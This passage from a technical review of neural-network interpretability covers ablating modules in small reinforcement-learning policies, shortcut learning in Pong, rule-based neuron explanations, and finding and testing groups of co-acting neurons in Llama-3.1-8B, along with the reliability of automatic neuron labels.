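The failure rate needs a comparison with that of an agent that ignores the obstacles. If three obstacles are spread evenly over the grid and walls stop the agent, random steps up and down should hit an obstacle about 15% of the time. The observed 8% suggests that the agent still avoided obstacles, but the 15% is a rough estimate. Running a random policy with the same two moves would give the actual figure.

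How cleanly a module controls one axis of movement depends on how strongly the network was regularised during training. In the task where the agent must go to the correct key, saturating one module of a strongly regularised network reduced up and down moves from 51.0% of the total to 2.4%. In a weakly regularised network, saturating the second module reduced left and right moves only from 49.9% to 28.0%, so calling it "the left/right module" would overstate its control.

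The evidence on negation is less consistent. According to the main text, negation reduces the return more than saturation does, but some results in the appendix contradict this. A larger reduction would make sense if moving the wrong way is worse than not moving along that axis at all. The main text also gives the average loss of return under saturation as 36%, whereas the appendix figures give 40%.

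### How much of the result is guaranteed

If a module contains the output neurons for "up" and "down", saturating it will eliminate those moves almost by construction. Saturating just those two neurons would have the same effect, because a bias of −50 is enough to rule out both moves. Losing the moves is therefore no evidence that the algorithm put the right hidden neurons in the module.

The behaviour that remains is more informative. If the up/down module had contained hidden neurons that the policy needs for moving left and right, disabling it should have damaged those moves too. The agent reached most of the goals that were still reachable, so the module probably contained few such neurons. This doesn't show that the module included all the hidden neurons needed for moving up and down.

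Disabling the module's hidden neurons but not its output neurons would test this. The agent would still sometimes move up and down, but if the group is complete, these moves should no longer depend on where the goal and the obstacles are. The control would be to disable the same number of randomly chosen hidden neurons from the same layers. If that disrupted vertical movement just as much and affected horizontal movement just as little, the detection algorithm would have added nothing beyond the list of outputs.

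### Replacing activations instead of weights

Setting weights to −50 puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Soligo and colleagues suggest that changing activations instead of weights may offer more insight, because it can keep the activations within their natural distribution. Two common methods are mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over many recorded steps, and resampling ablation, which replaces it with its value from another recorded step chosen at random.

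A hypothetical module shows how the results can differ. It adds 4 to the score of "up" when the goal is above the agent, which is true a quarter of the time, and nothing otherwise. Nothing else affects the score of "up", and the other three moves always score 0.

| Intervention | Contribution to "up" | Chance of moving up, goal above | Chance of moving up, goal elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 0 | 95% | 25% |
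| Contribution fixed at −50 | −50 | 0% | 0% |
| Contribution reversed | −4 or 0 | 0.6% | 25% |
| Contribution set to zero | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 48% | 48% |
| Resampling ablation | 4 in a quarter of steps, otherwise 0 | 42% | 42% |

Fixing the module's contribution at −50 stops the agent from moving up at all, which suggests that the module switches that move on or off. Resampling the contribution leaves the overall frequency of moving up at 42%, as in the intact policy, but removes the connection between moving up and the goal. This shows more precisely that the module determines when the agent moves up.

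Mean ablation also removes that connection, but it sets the module's contribution to 1, a value the module never produces, so later layers may respond unusually. Resampling avoids this if it copies the whole module's activations from a single step. Drawing each neuron's value from a different step could produce combinations that never occur.

In a policy, even resampled activations become unnatural after a while, because they were recorded from the intact agent, and an agent with a disabled module soon reaches situations that the intact one would have avoided. It therefore makes sense to first measure how the intervention changes the next move on recorded observations, and then run whole episodes to see how the changes add up.

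### Pong and the opponent's paddle

Inspecting a policy's connections can sometimes reveal a possible flaw before anyone disables a module. Soligo and colleagues trained a Pong policy that used the position of the opponent's paddle, which a player doesn't need to know to return the ball. This opponent followed the ball, so the height of its paddle was a good clue to the height of the ball. The policy had probably learned a shortcut, a cue that works in training but can fail elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues planned to cut the connections from the opponent's position to find out how much the policy depended on it.

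*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already described the symptom in agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball. The agents often beat that opponent with the full 21 points, but they did no better than random moves against a human or an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, traced the problem to its cause in the Atari version of the game. The vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle were more than 99% correlated. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing, the performance of agents trained on screen images fell to that of a random policy. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a decision, had not revealed the problem,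 because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that played for the right reasons.

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the shortcut because their own agents use a decision tree, which chooses a move through a series of yes-or-no tests on named quantities. The tree tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Removing the opponent from the tree's inputs produced agents that could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

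The Pong policy of Soligo and colleagues is transparent in a similar way. The policy cannot use an input that has no outgoing weights, so a sparse network narrows down what the policy could depend on. But a connection shows only that the policy can use an input, so we still have to hide the opponent to find out how much it matters. This transparency also comes from sparsity rather than modularity, because the only module was the whole network.

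### Describing policy neurons with rules

Counting moves shows which actions a module controls, but not which observations it uses to choose between them. Decision trees can show the latter. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2023), Wang, Xiao and colleagues fitted a tree to each neuron in a chosen layer of small policies. The policies balanced a pendulum, made a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run, and steered a car from camera images.

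The method records the agent's state and the neuron's activation at every step, then trains a decision tree to predict the activation from the state. Each path through the tree is a rule that applies when all the conditions along the path are met. For one neuron in the driving policy, the tree contained two tests of the car's distance from the centre of the lane and one test of its heading. Its paths distinguished between driving stably in the centre, being on the left, being on the right, and being on the right but pointing left. A second model predicts the most likely path from the activation, so it can identify the rule even when the agent has no direct access to the state.

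In the running task, one neuron followed the phases of the stride. Another was most active when the cheetah was about to trip or flip forwards. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures.

Wang and colleagues also measured how specific each rule was to a single neuron by comparing how much information the best and second-best neurons carried about it. Networks that scored higher on this measure tended to have shorter and simpler explanations, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.77 across the three tasks. Shorter explanations are easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the rules cover only a single moment and that a person must choose the quantities they can mention. A neuron that tracks a quantity that wasn't chosen will get a misleading rule.

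Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, automated part of that choice. Their networks estimate the value of each action, and the agent takes the best one. They divide each continuous quantity, such as speed, into intervals at the points where the expected return changes most. A search then joins these intervals with "and", "or" and "not" to find the formula that best matches when a neuron is active. The score is the Jaccard similarity:

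$$J=\frac{\text{states where the neuron is active and the formula is true}}{\text{states where at least one of the two holds}}$$

In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, one neuron matched "left leg and right leg touching the ground" with a score of 0.984. But a high score can be uninformative, because a formula that is always true scores 0.95 for a neuron that is active in 95% of states. Jiang and colleagues excluded neurons that were active in fewer than 5% of states, but mention no upper limit.

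This may matter for another LunarLander neuron, which scored 0.999 with a much longer formula. Jiang and colleagues interpret the neuron as a detector of "high-energy" states, but the formula is also true whenever the right leg is off the ground and the horizontal speed is between −0.34 and 0.48, which includes hovering on the spot. The neuron might just be active for most of the flight.

Jiang and colleagues tested their formulas by changing the observation. Moving the spacecraft from the right of the landing pad to the left switched off a neuron that matched "on the right", and the agent fired a different engine. In the card game Blackjack, changing the player's total from 20 to 14 switched off a neuron for high totals, and the agent took another card instead of stopping.

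They present these cases as causal evidence, but a change in the observation affects every neuron that depends on it. A sensible Blackjack agent would make the same switch even without that neuron. To show that the neuron matters, one would have to keep the observation fixed and change only the neuron's activation.

Jiang and colleagues also found that single neurons matched formulas less well in wider networks, although these networks still solved the task. This is a reason to describe modules instead. The same kind of tree could predict a module's contribution to each action score, and resampling the module would then show whether the agent's moves stop following the rule.

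### Predicting behaviour in new situations

A description that fits the recorded episodes may still be wrong. In the original game of Pong, for example, "the policy follows the ball" and "the policy follows the opponent's paddle" predict almost the same moves, but they predict different moves when the opponent stands still.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of such tests, made by editing the memory of Atari games while they run. In one version of Pong, the opponent stops moving whenever the ball travels towards the agent. In a version of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, all the cars stand still.

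Most of the changes make the games easier for people or leave them equally hard, so a drop in an agent's score suggests that it relied on a shortcut, not that the task became harder. Every type of agent tested scored lower overall on the altered games. The tests don't examine modules, but they create situations in which a description of a module can fail.

For a grid policy, the description "this module handles vertical movement" should let us predict how the agent behaves when goals and obstacles are in arrangements that are rare in training. If the left/right module is resampled, the agent should still reach a goal directly above it and hold back when an obstacle blocks the way. If the obstacles stop moving, the two modules should remain as separate as before. A tree fitted to the module should also show when its rule stops applying, for example when the goal is further away than it ever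 was in training.

A description can be right even when the agent fails. Someone who describes the Pong policy as following the opponent's paddle should expect it to miss the ball when the opponent stands still, so a miss in that case supports the description.

Scoring should focus on steps where the description predicts a change, because in most ordinary steps anyone could guess that the agent will move towards the goal without knowing anything about its modules.

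## Finding groups of neurons that language models use together

The modular policies had at most a few modules each, so researchers could examine them by hand. Shilov and colleagues found and tested thousands of groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 feedforward neurons each. Llama is a language model, not a policy, but it also maps an input to a choice. Given a text prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

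Neuron community discovery links neurons that influence the same predictions, not neurons that are merely active together. It doesn't need a list of behaviours to look for.

### Linking neurons that matter to the same predictions

For each prompt, the method estimates how much every feedforward neuron contributes to the prediction at the last token:

$$s_i=\left|h_i\,g_i\right|,\qquad g_i=\frac{\partial}{\partial h_i}\log p(\hat y)$$

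Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $\hat y$ is the model's most likely token, and $g_i$ is the gradient of that token's log-probability. This is the absolute value of the activation-times-gradient attribution described at the beginning, so neurons are scored by magnitude alone, whether they support or oppose the prediction.

The method keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, for a total of 150 per prompt. Shilov and colleagues leave out the last two layers because importance there seems to spread over more neurons, even on a single prompt. Ranking neurons within their own layer probably helps the method keep redundant ones. If neurons in several layers have the same function, each may have a low score, but it only has to be among the top five in its layer.

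The scores were checked against 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had identified as taking part in addition. The 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average scores on addition prompts included 17 of the 28. For questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 known neurons. Forty neurons chosen at random from the layer would include fewer than one known neuron on average.

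The method then counts how many prompts have both members of each pair of neurons on their lists. These co-occurrence counts favour popular neurons, which often appear together by chance. Shilov and colleagues therefore replace each count with a z-score, which measures how unusual the count is given how often each neuron appears. A simple version is

$$z_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}-e_{ij}}{\sqrt{e_{ij}}},\qquad e_{ij}=\frac{n_i\,n_j}{N}$$

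where $N$ is the number of prompts, $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of prompts that list each neuron, $n_{ij}$ is the number that list both, and $e_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance.

Suppose there are ten million prompts, and neurons A and B each appear on a million lists. They would be expected to share 100,000 lists by chance. If they share exactly that many, their z-score is 0. Neurons C and D each appear on only 1,000 lists, so they would be expected to share 0.1 by chance. If they share 50, their z-score is 158. With raw counts, the link between A and B would be 2,000 times as strong as the link between C and D, although only C and D seem related.

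The graph links two neurons if they co-occur on at least five prompts and have a z-score of at least 8. The minimum count matters for rare neurons, because C and D would have a z-score of 9 after sharing only three lists.

### Dividing the graph at six resolutions

Shilov and colleagues divide this graph with the Leiden algorithm, which *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) introduced to correct a fault in the Louvain algorithm. Louvain can return a group whose parts have no links to each other. This happens when the only node connecting two halves of a group moves to another group. Louvain moves nodes one at a time, and each remaining node may have enough links within its own half to stay where it is. Once Louvain merges the group into a single node, it can no longer separate the halves. In tests on several networks, up to 25% of Louvain's groups were badly connected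 and up to 16% were disconnected.

Leiden adds a step before merging. It breaks each group into single nodes and reassembles them, joining nodes only within the original group and only where they are well connected to it. It picks at random among the joins that raise the score, with larger gains more likely. The reassembled pieces then become the nodes of the smaller graph, so a piece can still leave its group later. Every group that Leiden returns is connected.

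The score is also different. Instead of modularity Q, Shilov and colleagues use the Constant Potts Model, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, introduced:

$$H=\sum_C\left[W_C-\gamma\,\frac{n_C(n_C-1)}{2}\right]$$

$W_C$ is again the total weight of the links inside group $C$, $n_C$ is the number of neurons in it, and $\gamma$ is the resolution, a penalty for each pair of neurons in the same group. Merging two groups raises the score only if the average link weight between their neurons exceeds $\gamma$, counting missing links as 0.

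This fixes the fault in Q shown by the ring of 30 clusters. Two neighbouring clusters of five nodes have one link among 25 possible pairs, an average of 0.04, so any $\gamma$ between 0.04 and 1 keeps them apart, however many clusters the ring has. The score also has no random baseline, so using it requires no assumption about which neurons could connect, and the z-scores already allow for chance.

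In a small example of $\gamma$'s effect, links of weight 300 connect neurons 1, 2 and 3 to one another and neuron 4 to neuron 3 only. Adding neuron 4 to a group made up of the other three changes the grouping score by $300 - 3\gamma$.

| Resolution $\gamma$ | Best groups |
|---|---|
| 32 or 64 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 together |
| 128 or 256 | 1, 2 and 3 together; 4 alone |
| 512 or 1,024 | Every neuron alone |

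No single resolution suits every mechanism, so Shilov and colleagues run the algorithm at all six of these values and pool the groups. They chose the six from 14 candidates by finding the combination that explained the most prompts. Repeating the search on the discovery prompts alone gave the same six.

These values would not carry over to another dataset. In the simple version above, the z-score for a given relationship grows with the square root of the number of prompts. With a tenth of the data, the same pair of neurons would have a link about a third as strong, and $\gamma$ would have to be lower to keep them in the same group.

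Shilov and colleagues discard groups of more than 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which appear on the lists of more than 20% of prompts.

### Three tests on new prompts

To test a group, Shilov and colleagues set chosen activations to zero at the last token and compare the new next-token probabilities with the original ones. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

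$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after the intervention. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If the intact model was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that its probability fell to 82%, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it fell to 50%.

A group has to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same set of layers.

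| Test | Feedforward neurons set to zero in these layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity of the group | Only the group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Necessity of the layers | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

The last test excludes layers that the model could do without.

A group can pass on a subset of the layers that contain its neurons. Shilov and colleagues list those layers in order and test every unbroken stretch of the list. A group spread over six layers has 21 such stretches and needs to pass on only one, so large groups get many chances to pass.

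A prompt counts as explained if at least one group passes, but the group only partially explains the prediction. A passing group accounts for what the feedforward neurons in its layer add to the prediction at the last token. The attention layers still work normally, as do the feedforward neurons in all other layers and at all earlier tokens, and these parts may contribute most of the prediction.

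### How many predictions the groups explain

Shilov and colleagues built the graph from ten million prompts and tested the groups on about 8.9 million new prompts, after removing duplicates. Half of the main dataset came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical texts.

| Largest group allowed | Layers explained by one group | Share of held-out prompts |
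|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

The best single resolution, $\gamma$ = 256, explained 5.7% of prompts on its own. At that resolution, just ten groups covered about 1.5%.

Shilov and colleagues compare the 10.3% with a random baseline of 3%, but the baseline comes from a separate, smaller run with one million prompts. In that run, the real groups explained 9.94% and the random ones 2.91%. This is the fair comparison, and the real groups still explained more than three times as much as the random ones.

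To create the random groups, Shilov and colleagues took groups that had explained at least one prompt and shuffled neurons among them within each layer. Each shuffled group therefore kept its size and layers and contained only neurons from successful groups. This is a much stricter control than drawing neurons from the whole model, because most neurons do little on any given prompt.

The baseline exists only for explanations of at least one layer, not for the 8.7% or the 3.3%. A shuffled group would need suitable neurons in several layers at once to reach those levels, so its coverage should drop faster than that of the real groups, but this has not been measured.

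The same experiment compared ways of scoring neurons. Groups based on the size of activations alone explained 2.72% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups, which had an advantage because the gradient-based method had already selected their neurons. Groups based on the gradient alone explained 6.31%. Even allowing for the shuffled groups' advantage, these results suggest that the gradient provides most of the useful information.

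Human choices also partly shaped the search. Shilov and colleagues added about 470,000 prompts from sources such as program code, quiz questions and memorised texts to target behaviours they already expected to depend on few neurons. They also added about 416,000 such prompts to the evaluation, though these make up less than 5% of it.

### Six neurons for "an"

One group promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in "an", so the group rarely matters elsewhere. To measure how often it matters when "an" appears, Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. They then tested six of its neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

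| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The intact model gave its top token a probability of 0.57 on average. Its top token after "Diagnostic services play an" was "essential", with a probability of 0.75, but without the six neurons it was "crucial".

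Removing all but ten of the 86,016 feedforward neurons in these layers hardly changed the model's predictions after "an". Removing just the six neurons changed them more. Some of the other neurons probably promote words like "crucial", which fit the meaning but not the article, and the six normally outweigh them.

The group mattered on only some prompts. Without it, the model could still predict "example" after a common phrase such as "to give you an".

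### Why removing one neuron may do nothing

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of keeping or removing them on 100 prompts that the group had passed. They held the other neurons in these layers at zero, except the "always on" ones.

| Members kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
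| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Each neuron pushes the prediction in the same direction, and together they push further than necessary.

An invented example in which six neurons have equal votes shows why the loss of one vote goes unnoticed. Suppose words that start with a vowel initially score 3 points below other words, and each neuron adds 1.5 points to their score. They end up 6 points ahead, so the probability of a vowel is $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or 99.8%.

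| Neurons removed | Total score | Probability of a vowel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 6 | −3 | 5% |

Disabling neurons one at a time would make all six look unimportant. But the real measurements don't show exactly what would happen in the intact model, where the other neurons in these layers could compensate for a disabled neuron's contribution or counteract the remaining contributions.

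Other groups depend on a single member. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copies names from earlier in the text. When a prompt about malware had mentioned "Delta.exe", the intact model repeated "Delta" with near certainty, but without the group it predicted "location". Removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is essential to the group, but this doesn't show that it could copy names alone.

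Groups like this may explain part of the random baseline. If one neuron accounts for most of a layer's effect, a shuffled group that happens to include it could pass the test in that layer regardless of its other members.

### Labelling groups with a language model

Passing the tests shows that a group matters to certain predictions, but not what those predictions have in common. To find out, Shilov and colleagues had a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, label the 5,281 groups at $\gamma$ = 256 that had explained at least ten held-out prompts. For each group, gpt-5.6-terra received up to 100 of these prompts, shortened to their last 200 characters, with the actual next token and the studied model's top three predictions before and after removing the group.

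Yu and colleagues based their labels only on texts that activated a module. The effect of removing a group is also useful evidence of what it does. For example, removing one group makes the word "fraction" appear in many unrelated contexts, so the group probably suppresses that word.

The labelling model assigned each group to one of 23 categories, which Shilov and colleagues combined into eight classes.

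| Class | Example | Share of explained prompts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completing "made up" | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | Holding down "fraction" | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | Choosing "is" or "are" after "there" | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | Finishing a word split into several tokens | 6.0% | 8.0% |
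| Topic | Favouring words about football | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Copying a name or adding numbers | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | No clear pattern | 2.5% | 5.3% |

The prompt shares cover only prompts that the labelled groups explained. Grammar groups are rare but apply widely, whereas a typical phrase group handles a single expression, such as "each other". Retrieval and computation, which includes copying and arithmetic, accounts for few prompts. So most of what the method has found so far is quite simple.

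People still did part of the work. Shilov and colleagues wrote the categories themselves, and the instructions to the labelling model refer to a manual review of 1,378 groups. For a policy, someone would first have to work out a different set of categories.

In a separate request, the labelling model described each group in a sentence, along with a typical prompt and the effect of removing the group. The instructions asked for enough detail to write more prompts of the same kind. Such prompts would be a good test of a description, because the group should pass on them if the description is correct. Shilov and colleagues report no such test, and they warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

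### How reliable are automatic labels?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) supports that warning. It examines labels that GPT-4 wrote for single neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In a sample of 300 labels from the best-scoring 0.6%, neurons were active on 64% of the text that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the text that activated them fitted the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

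The labels had scored well because the scoring was too easy. GPT-4 used each label to predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001", the label can still get a perfect score, because a random excerpt is very unlikely to contain "2001". Testing a label properly requires examples chosen to expose its errors, such as excerpts that contain "2001" in this case.

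Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons in the way their labels implied. If certain neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried this with neurons for numbers, verbs, times and places. Except for numbers, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the labels had missed influential neurons. They found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, which supports labelling groups instead.

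Shilov and colleagues avoid part of this problem by labelling only groups that have already changed predictions. But a label can still be too broad or too narrow, because the labelling model receives only prompts on which the group passed and has no examples of where the group stops mattering. Including prompts on which the group failed, especially ones similar to those it passed, could make the labels more precise.

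Labels have improved since 2023, at least by automatic measures. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported that they were about as good as a human expert's. However, these measures are now in doubt. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies structural shortcuts in the evaluation data.

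Another way to check a label is to change the form of an input while keeping its content. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) does this for features of Google's Gemma models. It selects features that respond to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then counts how often they fail to respond when the sentence appears in another script or wording. If a label names only the content and is accurate, the feature should respond every time. Similarly, a group of neurons in a policy labeled "obstacle ahead" should respond wherever on the grid the obstacle appears.

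*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that comparing automatic explanations with earlier human findings can mislead, because the system may have memorised the published analysis or relied on superficial cues, and the human explanation may be incomplete. Grammar and arithmetic in language models are popular research subjects, so a labelling model may recognise a known result instead of inferring it from the data. This risk should be lower for a newly trained policy.

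### Grouping the prompts first

In an earlier paper, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) worked in the opposite order. They first grouped prompts that the language model Pythia-70M seemed to process in similar ways, then searched for the parts of the model responsible for each group's predictions. Pythia-70M is less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

The parts were not neurons but features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

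$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ holds the activations, each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i$ is how active that feature is, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is whatever the features fail to capture. Here the collection was 64 times as large as the number of activations, and the uncaptured part accounted for 1 to 15% of their variance.

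Marks and colleagues selected prompts on which the model had predicted the next token correctly and confidently. They left out cases where the same pair of tokens had appeared earlier, because repetition would have dominated the results. They then clustered the prompts by the model's activations, estimated effects on the prediction, or gradients. Spectral clustering was practical for 8,192 prompts, but for 100,000 they had to compress the gradients and use k-means.

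For each cluster, they used attribution to find the features that contributed most to predicting the correct token, and the connections between them. This produced thousands of circuits, each a small network of features that accounts for one kind of prediction. One cluster contained sequences in which the next item is a number, as in "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2", "Chapter 3". Its circuit included features that detect a particular number in a repeated pattern and others that increase a number by one.

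The circuits also showed that grouping by prompts can combine separate mechanisms that produce the same output. One cluster, of prompts followed by "to", looked like a single behaviour, but its circuit contained one mechanism for constructions like "They were excited to" and another for those like "They asked us to". By contrast, Shilov and colleagues would link the neurons of the two mechanisms only if they often mattered to the same prediction. An advantage of the circuits is that a feature can belong to any number of them, instead of only one group.

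Shilov and colleagues also tested far more of what they found than Marks and colleagues, who describe evaluating their automatic clusters and circuits as an open problem. Marks and colleagues did carefully test circuits for subject–verb agreement, where people had chosen the prompts. On new sentences, fewer than 100 features preserved most of the model's performance, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

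This seems to contradict the small groups of neurons in Llama and the small neuron circuits that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found for the same grammatical task. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues included single coordinates of the signals passed between layers, which no non-linear function has acted on. Arora and colleagues used a different attribution method and counted only feedforward neurons after the non-linear function, as Shilov and colleagues do.

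In another experiment, Marks and colleagues showed that descriptions of features can be accurate enough to act on. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. A person examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, mostly because they concerned gender. These judgments were predictions, because the person made them before seeing the effect of removing the features. Removing the 55 features raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered the classifier's agreement with gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, where 50% would mean no relationship.

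A person wrote the descriptions in that experiment, though, and people also make mistakes. Volunteers who described features for Marks and colleagues often noticed a text's topic but overlooked its grammar, writing "text about politics" where "plural nouns" would have been correct.

### What the search can miss

About 90% of the prompts remain unexplained in Llama. Small groups may still play a part in them, because the method can miss groups. It finds a group only if the discovery prompts contain the group's behaviour often enough, attribution ranks its neurons among the top five in their layers, and the Leiden algorithm puts them together. Each step favours common behaviours. The groups found also depend on which prompts and resolutions the researchers use.

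The limit of five neurons per layer makes large groups harder to find. One group for multiplication has 42 neurons in four layers, but a single prompt can contribute at most 20 of them. The algorithm can assemble such a group only from many prompts that each contribute a different part.

The method also examines only the last token. For "2+5=", it could find neurons that add the numbers at the end, but not neurons that process the 2 and the 5 when those tokens appear. A policy that receives its whole observation at once would not have this problem, but one with memory might, because neurons at an earlier step can influence a later action.

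The Leiden algorithm also assigns each neuron to exactly one group at a given resolution. Pooling the groups from all six resolutions loosens this restriction slightly, since a neuron can be in a different group at each. Shilov and colleagues suggest letting groups overlap in future work. Another option is to split the weights into parts, so that one neuron can contribute to several parts.

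## Splitting weights instead of neurons

A partition of neurons fails when one neuron serves several functions. Suppose a hidden neuron in the grid policy helps the agent move vertically and avoid obstacles. If the algorithm puts it in the vertical group, the obstacle group is incomplete, and disabling the vertical group also makes the agent collide more often. Putting it in the obstacle group reverses the problem. If superposition is common, many neurons will serve several functions in this way.

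Weights are a finer unit than neurons. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that the weights do the computing and that a neuron can be little more than a wire that carries the result. Two functions can share a neuron and still use different incoming weights.

### Training a mask over frozen weights

To find the weights behind a function, Csordás and colleagues train a network on its whole task and then freeze it. They choose a subtask, such as addition in a network that can add and multiply, and train a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Every weight has a trainable number $l_i$, and the mask keeps the weight with probability $1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9. At each step, the method draws a 0 or a 1 for every weight, multiplies the weights by these values, and adjusts the numbers $l_i$ to reduce

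$$L=L_{\text{subtask}}+\alpha\sum_i l_i$$

where $L_{\text{subtask}}$ is the error on the subtask and $\alpha$ sets the pressure to remove weights. A weight survives only if the subtask needs it enough to resist this pressure. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. It allows no values between 0 and 1, because rescaling the weights could create a function that the network never had.

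The mask for addition should preserve addition and destroy multiplication. Inverting the mask, so that it keeps only the weights it used to remove, should preserve multiplication and destroy addition. If both happen, the two functions use separate weights. This test works only for functions that share no weights, because inverting the mask also removes any shared weights and so damages both functions.

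Csordás and colleagues used these tests to check whether networks specialise, using different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when a function occurs twice. All their networks learned from labelled examples, and none was a policy.

The test of specialisation was to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the first and last layers than in between. When an ordinary feedforward network kept only its addition weights and the input specified multiplication, it tended to add anyway. A recurrent network (an LSTM) tended to give invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more intertwined.

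In the test of reuse, the networks computed two separate sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own inputs and outputs. A network could learn addition once and use it for both. The table gives the accuracy after masking; chance accuracy is 1%.

| Weights kept | Feedforward: first sum / second sum | LSTM: first sum / second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the mask for the first sum | 100% / 1% | 100% / 1% |
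| All the others | 20% / 94% | 2% / 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. The 20% also shows that a mask can miss some weights that are able to perform a function. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reusing the same weights is difficult because the network would have to route both pairs of numbers to the same place, and ordinary weights transform data as they move it. A policy might similarly learn one check for obstacles in its row and another for those in its column, so a search for a single obstacle detector could find several.

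Csordás and colleagues trained masks for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, keeping the output layer intact. Removing the weights that a mask excluded greatly reduced accuracy on the missing class and hardly affected the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues had found that clusters of neurons in such classifiers seldom matched classes. The masks may have succeeded because they select weights rather than neurons, but their training also used the class labels.

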